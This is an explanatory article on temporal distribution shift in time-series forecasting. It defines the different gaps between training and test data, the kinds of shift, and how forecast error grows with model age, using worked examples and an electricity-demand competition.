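# Temporal distribution shift in time-series prediction: how a gap between training and test data degrades models

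## How forecasting models are trained in time order, and what counts as a gap

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly employment. A forecasting model learns from past values, sometimes along with other variables such as the weather, and predicts later ones. Its training data end on some date, and people use the model after that date. If the process behind the data has changed by then, the patterns the model learned may no longer hold and its errors may grow. Such a change, called temporal distribution shift, can alter the mix of inputs the model receives, the rule that links an input to the right answer, or both.

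Writers often use the phrase "gap between training and test data" to mean several different things. A bank has one kind of gap if it waits four months to learn which payments were fraudulent, and a utility has another if it still runs last year's model. One system can have several gaps of very different lengths, and a remedy for one may not help with another. They are easier to distinguish in a real forecasting task with dates.

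### A dated example

In early 2021 the engineers' association IEEE ran a competition to forecast electricity demand in an undisclosed place. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (De Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry. Contestants received hourly demand from 18 March 2017 onwards, along with weather data, and had to predict demand for every hour of each day from 18 January to 16 February 2021. For each of those days, they had demand figures only up to 8 a.m. the day before.

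A model's lookback window is the stretch of past values it receives. One of the winners' simpler models was an autoregression, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of earlier values of the same series. It used the load at the same hour on three recent days and on the same weekday in each of the previous six weeks, so its lookback window reached back six weeks. The horizon, written H, is the number of future steps to predict at once, here 24. The label is the true value of what the model predicts. In plain forecasting, the label is a later piece of the series. For the forecast made on 17 January, it is the load that the meters recorded on 18 January.

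*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the usual way to cut a series into training examples for a model that predicts the next value from the past p values. Each example is a table row of p + 1 consecutive observations, and each row starts one step after the previous one, so a series of n observations yields n − p examples. If the model instead predicts the next H values (the horizon) from the past L values (the lookback window), each example spans L + H values and the series yields n − L − H + 1 examples.

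Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss. The most common loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and labels. The competition's organisers instead scored entries by mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them. The choice affects which forecast is best, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error while the median minimises absolute error, as Ziel (2021) points out in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, which describes the third-placed entry.

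### Splitting the calendar

In many machine-learning tasks, researchers set aside a random part of their data for testing. Doing this with a time series could put Wednesday in the training data and Tuesday in the test data. According to the documentation for *TimeSeriesSplit*, a tool in the Python library scikit-learn, ordinary splitting methods would train on the future and evaluate on the past. Forecasters therefore split the data by date. They fit parameters on a training period, use a later validation period to choose between models and settings, and measure final performance on a still later test period. De Vilmarest and Goude fitted their basic models on data up to 1 January 2020, used errors from the month before the competition to choose which models to combine, and tested on the competition's thirty days.

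Hewamalage and colleagues call an evaluation fixed-origin when the last known data point stays in place and the model forecasts everything after it. In a rolling-origin evaluation, that point moves forward, the model makes a new forecast from each position, and the analyst may refit the model on the newly arrived data. The competition used a rolling origin, with a new batch of data each day.

How much an early cut-off date reduces a forecast's accuracy depends on whether the series is stationary. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties, such as its mean, variance and correlation with its own past, stay constant over time. In such a series, data from 2017 would be as good a guide to 2021 as data from 2020. Electricity demand is not stationary, because it follows the seasons and can also change abruptly. The seasonal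 changes do no harm as long as the model knows the date. When lockdowns began in March 2020, however, the load in the competition data dropped and its usual weekly pattern broke down, and Ziel observes that peak-hour load in early 2021 was still below that of previous years.

Because of this break, it mattered whether a contestant's model was frozen, meaning that its parameters did not change after training. De Vilmarest and Goude's linear regression, frozen at the start of 2020, had a mean absolute error of 22.8 megawatts over the test month. They also ran the same regression with a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises the coefficients as new observations arrive, and the best of their updating schemes reduced the error to 11.2 megawatts. That figure slightly overstates the benefit of updating, because the best scheme was picked after the results were known. Some schemes made forecasts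 worse. A small neural network had an error of 16.7 megawatts when frozen and 22.9 under a version of the filter that weights the whole history equally. Ziel re-estimated his models for each new forecast, using stretches of recent data from 28 to 1,123 days long. Models fitted to short stretches adapt faster to recent changes, while the long stretches contain enough years for models to learn annual effects.

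### Four gaps on one timeline

At 8 a.m. on 17 January 2021, a contestant is about to forecast all of 18 January. Here, "the gap" could mean any of four intervals.

| Gap | Runs from | Runs to | Length in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model age | last training example | moment of use | about 380 days for a model frozen in January 2020; two days or less for Ziel's models |
| Forecast lead | last observed value | first value to be predicted | 16 hours |
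| Label delay | arrival of an input | arrival of its complete label | 48 hours |
| Evaluation buffer | end of the training data | start of the test data | none |

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on data that were current at that moment. A model retrained today on records that ended six months ago is therefore already six months old. To measure the effect of age, they picked a deployment date at random, trained a model on the year of data ending on that date, and tested it a chosen number of days later. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of real financial systems, treats the delay in deploying a new model separately from the delay in labelling the data. A trained model that waits a month for approval is a month older when it is deployed.

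Forecast lead is the distance between the latest input and the first predicted value, and it can be long even for a newly trained model. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, write it as g, the number of steps that the forecast skips. The model receives values up to time t and predicts those from t + g + 1 to t + g + H. An ordinary forecast has g = 0, while their road-traffic benchmark includes leads of one to two years. In the electricity competition g was 16, for the hours between 8 a.m. and midnight. Slow publication also lengthens the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, sets up monthly economic forecasts that are issued the day before the target month begins. They appear to look one month ahead, but the latest published figure may describe a month before the one just ending, which makes the lead longer.

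Label delay is the wait for the answer. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) uses the term "verification latency" and defines it as the time at which the label becomes available minus the time at which the input did. A forecast of H steps cannot have a complete label until all H values exist. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, therefore treat H as the minimum delay and add a lag, ℓ, for metering, verification and data processing. If the forecast also has a lead, the count becomes

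d = g + H + ℓ.

For the forecast of 18 January, this gives 16 + 24 + 8 = 48 hours. That day ended 40 hours after the contestant's data stopped, but the data came in batches that ran to 8 a.m., so the label was complete only with the batch ending on the morning of 19 January.

Ignoring this delay can reverse a result. Fentazi and colleagues tested three simple correction methods on a standard dataset from an electricity transformer. When the methods could learn from each forecast's full label one step after the forecast, before most of the label existed, all three beat the naive forecast that nothing will change. They all did worse than the naive forecast once the researchers withheld each label until it was complete.

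An evaluation buffer is data that a researcher deliberately leaves out between training and test, so it exists only in experiments. Neighbouring examples share most of their values. If the label of one example is the next 24 hours, the label of the following example repeats 23 of them, and splitting the data between the two would train the model on values it must then predict. In scikit-learn, the "gap" parameter sets the number of examples to drop. With twelve observations numbered 0 to 11, test sets of two and a gap of two, the first of three splits trains on 0 to 3, skips 4 and 5, and tests on 6 and 7. The last trains on 0 to 7 and tests on 10 and 11. How long a buffer should be depends on what the test is meant to imitate. A buffer adds its own length to the time between training and test, so a researcher who wants to know how a model will perform six months after training can leave out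 six months of data.

### When data from the gap have no labels

In a plain series, later values serve as the labels for earlier forecasts, so most of a long gap becomes labelled as time passes. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025) gives an example with a forecast horizon of H = 3. At time 5 the model forecasts the values at times 6, 7 and 8, and the example becomes usable for training at time 8. In general, at time t, forecasts made at t − H or earlier have all their labels, the next H − 1 have some, and the current one has none. *Unmix Drift* (2026), which builds on Zhao and Shen's method, calls the current input an "unlabeled query" and compares it with the latest example whose label is complete.

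So when a contestant in January 2021 used a model frozen a year earlier, nearly all the data in between had labels, and a lack of labels doesn't explain why nobody had retrained the model. There may be other good reasons, such as cost or a slow approval process.

When the label is a separate measurement, it may arrive well after the inputs. A factory may record temperature and pressure every minute but learn the purity of its product only when a laboratory assay comes back. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* says that confirmed fraud labels often take one to six months to arrive, a "blind period" in which a model can deteriorate unnoticed. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patients recovering from surgery, whose doctors need several weeks of checks before they can label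 a trend as recovery or complication. In the paper's formal version, each time step t brings new inputs and the labels for the inputs of step t − d. The inputs from about the last d steps are therefore always unlabeled, and these are the ones that most resemble what the model will receive next.

Some labels never arrive, and the survey on delayed data streams treats these as having infinite delay. It distinguishes streams in which every label arrives late from streams in which some arrive late and others never do. The labels that do arrive may also be a skewed sample. For example, a bank's investigators mostly check payments the model has flagged, so the early labels provide little information about the fraud it missed.

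Labels can also change after they arrive. An employment figure for January may have one value in February and another in March, and an annual revision may change it again. Ahmed therefore defines two labels for the same month, the first published value and the value in force 180 days later. The label delay depends on which of the two the forecaster is trying to predict.

### When no record exists

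If a sensor was switched off, the inputs and labels for that period were never recorded. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) uses the hourly load of a Japanese research facility from January 2017 to May 2020. Meter failures and blackouts had caused missing values and outliers, so the researchers removed every affected day, which left 1,164 complete days out of 1,246.

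The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed some October data and left other data missing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *BLS handling of missing data*, explains that it could not collect some survey data for October or recover it afterwards. New India Abroad (2025), in *US cancels release of CPI report for October because of government shutdown*, reported that October payroll figures would be published late, with November's, but that the October unemployment rate, which depends on a survey of households, "will never be known". For consumer prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics later obtained most of the non-survey data, but not the survey prices.

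People usually fill in missing values like these, and a filled value can be mistaken for an observation. For October's rents, the Bureau of Labor Statistics applied its existing rules for missing data, which use the last price collected when nothing better is available. That is sensible for a price index, but a model trained on the result would learn from an assumption about October. Yin and colleagues found a worse problem in their traffic data. Earlier processing had filled in missing values by copying neighbouring ones forwards and backwards in time, and had used zeros where that failed. This made it impossible to tell a broken detector from an empty road, and the backward copying carried information from the future into the past. For their corrected benchmark, they returned to the daily records and marked whether each value was a real observation.

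Outages affect more examples than their length suggests. Fentazi and colleagues use a lookback window of 96 steps and a horizon of 24, so each example spans 120 values, and a single lost reading leaves 120 examples incomplete. An outage that lasts until the moment of forecasting adds its whole length to the forecast lead, because it moves the last observed value back by that much.

### Two cases that test the definitions

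Suppose a shop retrains its sales model every night and forecasts the next 30 days. If the model predicts all 30 days at once and trains only on complete examples, its newest training example began 30 days ago. Everything it has learned about how the present leads to the future is therefore at least 30 days old, despite the nightly retraining. The lead is zero and the label delay is 30 days. If the shop wants only the sales of the thirtieth day, the label delay is still 30 days, but the lead is 29 days and examples that began more recently don't have even partial labels.

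The shop could instead train a model to predict one day ahead and run it 30 times, feeding each prediction back in. Such a model can learn from yesterday's sales, so its age is about a day. However, Zhao and Shen note that errors accumulate over the steps, and they cite evidence that predicting all steps directly tends to work better over long horizons. Ziel used both approaches in the same entry. His autoregressions ran forward step by step, while for his best individual models, a type of regression with very many inputs, he trained a separate version for each horizon from 17 to 40 hours. Label delay therefore depends partly on the model's design, so two models making the same forecast can have different delays.

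The opposite case is an old model with fresh inputs. Time-series foundation models are large models trained once on many different series and then applied to new ones, often without further training. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live test of such models on 186 energy series. A model in that test may be a year old while its lookback window ends at the latest reading, so it has a long age but a short lead. Ahmed warns that a model downloaded today may have had the "future" values of a historical test in its training data, which would make its age at the time of the forecast negative in effect. TS-Arena avoids this problem by accepting only forecasts submitted before the true values exist.

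Recent inputs can make up for much of a model's age. The naive forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one, has no parameters that could become outdated, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that no method can beat it on a series that moves in purely random steps. The electricity competition provides a less extreme example. In the calm first two months of 2020, de Vilmarest and Goude's frozen autoregression had an error of 27.0 megawatts, clearly worse than the 19.9 of their frozen linear regression, which also used the weather and the calendar. In early 2021, after the break, the autoregression did better, with an error of 14.6 megawatts against 22.8. Its coefficients were just as old, but all its inputs were recent loads, which already reflected the new level of demand.

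Results from their frozen neural network support the same conclusion. De Vilmarest and Goude added a correction based on the network's own errors over the last 24 available hours, which reduced the error by about 3 percent in the calm months and by 57 percent in early 2021. The larger reduction comes from one month in one place, so we shouldn't expect gains of that size elsewhere. Fresh inputs also can't correct every problem. If households start to respond differently to a cold morning, a frozen model will still apply the old response, even to an accurate temperature.

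## What can change in the data during the gap

Households that respond to a cold morning in a new way are one example of a change during a gap. A winter with unusually many cold mornings is another, but there the old response is still correct, and a model that learned it well may need no correction. To separate such cases, researchers treat the data at time t as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y, and split it into two factors:

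P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels at time t is the product of P_t(x), how often each input occurs, and P_t(y | x), how likely each label is given input x. A forecasting model is trained to approximate the second factor. If the joint distribution differs between training and test, at least one of the two factors has changed.

### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

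Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. *AdaRNN* (Du, Wang et al., 2021) extends the definition to a time series with several periods, each with a different P(x) but all with the same P(y | x). The paper gives the example of a stock market in which financial indicators fluctuate while economic laws stay fixed. That assumption seems doubtful for a market whose traders learn from past prices.

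Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), whether or not the inputs change too. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new tax law, after which a taxpayer with the same records may no longer count as compliant.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Their example is medical diagnosis, where the label is a disease that causes the symptoms. During an epidemic more people are ill, but each ill person is as likely to cough as before. The probability that someone with a cough has the disease still rises. Suppose that 90 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people cough. If 1 percent of the population is ill, about 8 percent of those who cough have the disease, and if 10 percent is ill, half of them do. Label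 shift therefore usually brings concept drift with it. It fits problems in which a hidden state produces the readings, such as a fault that makes a machine vibrate, better than plain forecasting, where the inputs come before the label.

Different kinds of shift can produce the same change in the average label. Webb and colleagues imagine a factory that makes equal numbers of two products, each with a 10 percent defect rate. If the factory halves the rate for one product, the overall rate falls to 7.5 percent. The mix of products is unchanged, so this is concept drift without covariate shift. It isn't label shift either, because the improved product now accounts for a third of all defects instead of half. Similarly, average electricity demand can rise because the weather is colder or because people respond to cold differently.

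### How changes unfold over time

Many time series can be described as a level plus noise. The level can move steadily in one direction (a trend) or jump and stay at its new value (a level shift). The spread of the noise can also grow or shrink (a change of variance). An abrupt break, such as the start of the lockdowns in March 2020, can change any part of the process at a single date, including how it responds to its inputs. In a recurring regime, an earlier pattern returns, as when people switch between using a phone app one way at home and another way at work.

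Webb and colleagues define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length as the sum of all the small changes in between. Over exactly one year, an annual cycle has a long path but zero magnitude. A twelve-month-old model may therefore face a smaller seasonal shift than a six-month-old one. The only drifts that Webb and colleagues consider inherently predictable are cycles with a fixed element in their timing. The date and size of a market crash are much harder to anticipate.

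Concept drift can increase a model's errors without making it worse relative to the best possible model. For example, if the noise around the average outcome grows but the average stays the same, P(y | x) has changed, but the average is still the forecast that minimises squared error. A frozen model that predicts this average makes larger errors, but so does the best possible model, so its excess error stays at zero. A model that also predicts a range of likely values would do worse, because its ranges would now be too narrow. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) accounts for such differences by measuring non-stationarity with a quantity called discrepancy, which depends on the loss and the set of candidate models as well as the process itself.

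### Why the kinds of shift blur in forecasting

In a plain series, today's label is part of tomorrow's input, so a change in the rule soon changes the inputs. Suppose each value equals 10 plus half of the previous value, plus noise, so the series averages 20. Then the constant rises from 10 to 20. At the first step, the inputs still average 20 but the label averages 30, which is concept drift without covariate shift. This lasts only one step, because that label becomes the next input. The following values average 35, then 37.5, and so on towards 40.

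The rule linking past values to the next one can change while the distribution of a model's inputs stays the same. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus symmetric noise, and the coefficient then flips to −0.8. The distribution of individual values stays exactly the same, but a high value now tends to precede a low one. For a model with a lookback window of one value, the rule has reversed but the distribution of inputs has not changed. A model with a window of two values would also receive unfamiliar inputs, because neighbouring values now tend to lie on opposite sides of the average. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the length of the window.

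It also depends on which variables the model receives. If some variable z affects the label but is missing from the inputs, then

P_t(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P_t(z | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. The full rule P(y | x, z) may never change, yet the rule from x to y changes whenever the mix of z does. *DynaConF* (2022) makes a related point about trends and seasons. A model can handle them under a fixed rule if its inputs include something like the day of the week, but unobserved or new causes can change the rule itself. *Black-Mamba* (2026) likewise advises against treating temporal effects as drift if the inputs already encode them.

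*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists seasonal fluctuations and sensor recalibration as typical causes of covariate shift. Seasonal fluctuations fit that description only if the inputs reveal the season, and recalibration is a more doubtful example. Suppose a thermometer used to predict demand switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Demand still depends on the true temperature as before, but a reading of 50 now means a cool day instead of an impossibly hot one. The relationship between the recorded temperature and demand has changed, so a frozen model will predict demand incorrectly.

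### The same words for different changes

In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) use "temporal shift" for a change in the marginal distribution of the inputs or labels while the conditional distributions stay fixed. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) use it for any change over time in the inputs, the labels or the rule relating them. They mention house prices, which can depend on trends in housing policy and changes in public mood as well as location. *Drift Happens* (2026) also uses the broad sense. A method that removes temporal shift as Zhao and colleagues define it may therefore do nothing about much of what Cai and Ye describe.

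*Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies shifts by comparing windows of data. "Intra-space shift" is a difference in distribution between lookback windows from different times, and "inter-space shift" is a difference between a lookback window and its own horizon. Inter-space shift can occur without a gap or any change in the rule. For example, if a series rises by a fixed amount per step, the average of a horizon of length H exceeds the average of its lookback window of length L by (L + H)/2 times that amount. With a window of 96 steps and a horizon of 24, the difference is 60 times that amount in every example, so a model can learn it.

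Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, add a "spatial shift" between users or sensors, such as two solar installations with different output. If the test data contain new users as well as new dates, some of the lost accuracy may come from the new users rather than the gap. Berthelier and colleagues therefore keep one test set with only new dates and another with new dates and new users.

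| Change | Zhao and colleagues | Cai and Ye | Fan and colleagues | Berthelier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ between two times | temporal shift, if the rule stays fixed | part of temporal shift | intra-space shift | temporal shift |
| Rule differs between two times | concept drift, if the inputs stay fixed | part of temporal shift | no term | conditional shift |
| Lookback window differs from its own horizon | an example of temporal shift | no term | inter-space shift | no term |
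| Inputs differ between users | no term | no term | no term | spatial shift |

"Concept drift" is also used inconsistently. Webb and colleagues apply it to any change in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same, as Zhao and colleagues do. Under that strict definition, the series whose constant rose from 10 to 20 has concept drift at the first step, but neither concept drift nor covariate shift afterwards, because both P(x) and P(y | x) have then changed. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists other names for a change in P(y | x), including "real concept drift", "conditional shift" and "population drift". Zhao and colleagues also reserve "concept drift" for relations between the target and other series, and say that it is not an inherent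 problem in a single series. Under the wider definition, a single series can have concept drift, as in the example with the flipped coefficient.

Sources also disagree about whether non-stationarity is the same as concept drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats the two as equivalent for time series. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample in each direction. A process that draws a new random classification rule every N steps is stationary, because the data have the same distribution at every step when averaged over all the rules it could have drawn. Yet a model trained before a redraw is on average no better than guessing after it. A sine wave that starts at a random point drawn from slightly less than a full cycle is non-stationary, but two observations are almost always enough to work out the starting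 point and so the entire future. The paper suggests defining drift as a change that a model cannot cope with without retraining. This is close to what a forecaster cares about, though it makes drift a property of the model as well as of the data.

### Four test cases

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule. Such a model need not fail under covariate shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves this for a large set of problems. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training labels most probable, approaches the best predictor for the test inputs without using any test data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to

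Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples, and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information the training and test inputs carry about the parameters. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) For a straight line through the origin, the trace is simply the average squared test input divided by the average squared training input. Test inputs three times as large thus require nine times as many training examples for the same accuracy.

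A random walk fits this description. Each value equals the previous one plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Starting from a known value, the variance after t steps is tσ², so a model used long after training will often receive inputs outside its training range. The best one-step forecast is still always the last value, with a mean squared error of σ². *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) calls a process like this conditionally stationary. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Interpolants and Föllmer Processes* (2024) notes that its method can learn a non-stationary series if the rule from one value to the next is fixed. The random walk therefore undergoes covariate shift only, and a well-specified linear model need not fail, although a small error in its coefficient causes larger forecast errors as the values spread.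 An ordinary decision tree is misspecified because it predicts averages of training labels, so it fails once the walk climbs above all of them.

Suppose a model of heating demand in a northern city is trained on data from January to June and tested on data from July to December. If the input is the date, the training and test inputs don't overlap. When the true pattern is a single smooth annual wave, a model with three parameters (an average and the sizes of a sine and a cosine) can estimate them from six months of data and continue the wave. A model with a separate parameter for each month is also well specified, but it has no data for half of its parameters, so I_S in the formula above has no inverse. The model can't predict the missing months unless something else supplies those parameters. If the model receives only recent demand, without the date or the weather, the season becomes a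 hidden variable. A moderate load tends to come before a fall in April and before a rise in October, so the relation between the model's input and its target changes between training and test. Half a year of data also makes it hard to tell an annual cycle from a lasting trend.

When inflation doubles all prices, the rule that links inputs to outcomes stays the same only if it scales with prices. If a price typically changes by some percentage each month, whatever its level, doubling changes the inputs but not the rule, and a model of percentage changes works as well as before. Suppose instead that a price tends to return to 100, so that next month's price averages 50 plus half of this month's. Once all prices have doubled, the constant is 100 instead of 50. At a price of 200, the frozen model predicts 150, but the average outcome is 200. This is concept drift, and the model fails even though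 it was well specified for the old prices. If the forecaster divides every price by a price index, both the inputs and the rule are the same as before the inflation.

Berthelier and colleagues show that removing the level from every window can discard useful information. In their example, a signal has a ceiling. Two windows with the same shape have different futures if one is near the ceiling and the other is far below it, but a model that receives only the shape gets the same input for both.

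The spread of air conditioning can change electricity demand even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose that each home with air conditioning uses an extra 0.1 kilowatts for every degree above 22, and that the share of such homes rises from 10 to 60 percent. At 32 degrees, cooling then adds an average of 0.6 kilowatts per home, up from 0.1. A frozen model that receives only the temperature will underestimate demand on hot days, no matter how well specified it was or how much old data it was trained on. Its forecasts for cold days remain correct, so a test in January would show no loss of accuracy. Webb and colleagues call a change that affects only some input values "subconcept drift".

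In this example, only the homes that installed air conditioning changed their response. The share of homes with air conditioning is the hidden variable z. If the forecaster adds that share to the inputs, the rule becomes stable and the concept drift becomes covariate shift. A well-specified model can then account for the spread of air conditioning, if the share varied enough during training for the model to learn its effect.

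## Why error grows with the length of the gap

Air conditioning spreads over many years, so a demand model frozen before the spread begins is slightly wrong in its first summer and more wrong in each later one. How quickly such an error grows depends on how the rule from input to label moves. One input is enough to work this out. Suppose that

y_t = b_t x_t + noise,

where x_t is the input at step t, b_t is the response to it, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Scale the input so that its average square, E[x²], equals 1.

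Training ends at step 0 with the exact value b_0, and from then on the frozen model predicts b_0·x. In this section, g is the model's age in steps. After g steps, the best possible model would predict b_g·x. The noise adds the same amount to both models' errors, so it cancels, and the excess error is

E[(b_g x − b_0 x)²] = (b_g − b_0)² E[x²] = (b_g − b_0)².

Covariate shift alone adds no error to this well-specified model, but it can increase the error caused by concept drift. If the inputs have doubled in size by step g, E[x²] is 4, and the same change in b adds four times as much error.

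### Four ways for the rule to move

If b follows a random walk with step variance q, the difference b_g − b_0 is the sum of g independent changes. When this sum is squared, the products of different changes average zero, and the g squared changes average q each. The expected excess error is therefore g·q, which grows linearly with the length of the gap.

If b instead moves by the same amount d at every step, the changes never cancel. The difference after g steps is g·d and the excess error is (g·d)², so doubling the gap quadruples it.

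A third possibility is that b fluctuates around a fixed mean with variance V. Let φ, a number between 0 and 1, be the correlation between its values at neighbouring steps. In the simplest process of this kind, a first-order autoregression, the correlation between b_0 and b_g is φ^g. The expected squared difference between them is V + V − 2Vφ^g, or 2V(1 − φ^g), which levels off at 2V as the correlation approaches zero.

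Finally, b may stay constant until a single break of size D, which occurs with probability p at each step. The chance of no break in g steps is (1 − p)^g, so the expected excess error is (1 − (1 − p)^g)·D².

To compare the four, we use values that give each an excess error of 0.0001 after one step: q = 0.0001, d = 0.01, V = 0.001 with φ = 0.95, and D = 0.1 with p = 0.01.

| How b moves | Expected excess error | g = 1 | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
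|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | g·q | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Steady drift | (g·d)² | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Return to a mean | 2V(1 − φ^g) | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| One break | (1 − (1 − p)^g)·D² | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0063 | 0.010 |

If the noise has variance 1, a gap of 100 steps doubles the total squared error under steady drift and raises it by 1 percent or less in the other three cases. After ten steps, the errors in those three cases are almost identical. A forecaster who has tested a model only on short gaps can't tell which curve its error follows, so can't safely extrapolate to a long gap.

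If b both drifts steadily and takes random steps, the two errors add up to g·q + (g·d)². With q = 0.0001 and d = 0.001, the drift contributes a hundredth as much error as the random steps at g = 1. The two contributions are equal at g = 100, and at g = 1,000 the drift contributes ten times as much.

Except for the one for steady drift, these formulas give averages over many possible histories, and a single model may behave quite differently. With a break, a single model's excess error is zero until the break and 0.01 from then on, never an intermediate value such as 0.0063. A measured ageing curve that averages over many models or dates can therefore rise smoothly even if each model's error rose in a single jump.

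The third case also shows that the latest value of b is not always the best one to freeze. A model that uses the long-run mean of b has an expected excess error of V at every age. The model with b_0 does better only while φ^g is above one half, which for φ = 0.95 means the first 13 steps. A mixture with weight φ^g on b_0 and the rest on the mean is better than either, with an expected excess error of V(1 − φ^(2g)), which never exceeds V.

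### How much history to train on

Real models have to estimate parameters such as b from noisy data, and using more data means using older data. A simple example is a series whose level moves by d per step, plus noise with variance σ². Suppose a forecaster estimates the level as the mean of the last n values and uses that estimate to forecast g steps after the last value.

Averaging n values reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/n. But the values are on average (n − 1)/2 steps older than the newest one, so the estimate lags g + (n − 1)/2 steps behind the level it is meant to predict. The expected squared miss is

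σ²/n + d²(g + (n − 1)/2)².

With σ = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window at g = 0 has 27 values. Noise contributes 0.037 to the error and the lag contributes 0.017. At g = 100, the best window has 10 values, and noise contributes 0.100 and the lag 1.092. Keeping 27 values at this gap would raise the total error from 1.19 to 1.31.

The best window shrinks as the gap grows because the squared miss grows with the square of the average lag. Each additional old value increases the average lag by half a step, whatever the gap. When the average lag is A steps, that increase adds about d²·A to the squared miss. At g = 0 and n = 27, A is 13, and the next value would add about 0.0013 to the squared miss while reducing the error from noise by the same amount. With a gap of 100 steps and the same window, A is 113. The next value would still reduce the error from noise by only 0.0013, but it would add about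 0.011 to the squared miss.

Shortening the window recovers little of the loss, however. Of the 1.19 at g = 100, exactly 1 is (g·d)², the distance the level travels during the gap, and no choice of n can reduce it. A different model can. A straight line fitted to the last n values and extended g steps has an expected squared miss of

σ²/n + 12σ²(g + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1)),

as long as the drift really is steady. With 200 values and g = 100, this is about 0.065. So the short window is best only for a model that can't represent the trend, while a model that can represent it benefits from a long history. The line is also the riskier choice, because it will continue a trend that has stopped.

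The advice to shorten the window for a longer gap doesn't carry over to every kind of movement either. If the level follows a random walk with step variance q, the expected squared miss is

σ²/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) + g·q.

The gap adds the same g·q to the error for every window length n, so it doesn't change which window is best. With σ = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best window is about 173 values long at any gap. If the level returns to a mean, the best window gets longer as the gap grows, because the long-run mean becomes the best guess.

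*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which random shocks reweight the whole data distribution in every period. If sampling noise matters much more than the shocks, the best choice is to weight all the data equally. If the shocks matter much more and follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the best weights for predicting the next period put φ on the newest data and spread the remaining 1 − φ evenly over all periods. Exponentially declining weights, a common choice, are close to optimal for a slightly more complicated process.

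Discarding all the data from before a break is wasteful when the break is recent. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) summarises a result by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich that the best weights are constant within each regime and differ between regimes. For example, suppose a level with noise variance 1 jumped by 0.5, and there are 100 values from before the jump and 5 from after it. The mean of the 5 new values estimates the new level with an expected squared error of 0.20. Giving the old values a combined weight of 43 percent reduces this error to 0.11. Once there are 50 new values, the best combined weight for the old ones is only 7 percent. These weights depend on the date and size of the break, which a forecaster seldom knows exactly.

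The drift rate is usually unknown too, so window lengths are often chosen by trial and error. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) tests three window lengths on a simulated economy whose regression slope changes over time. A window of 40 observations gives erratic estimates, one of 160 gives smooth estimates that lag far behind the true slope, and one of 80 is the least bad. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, instead chooses the window that minimises an estimate of the forecast's expected squared error given the data so far.

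### Bounds for drifting distributions

The formulas above assume a particular kind of movement. Learning theorists have tried to drop that assumption and limit only the speed of change. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, asked how fast the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change while still allowing a classifier to reach an acceptable error rate. In this line of work, the distribution may change in any way, as long as consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart. One measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

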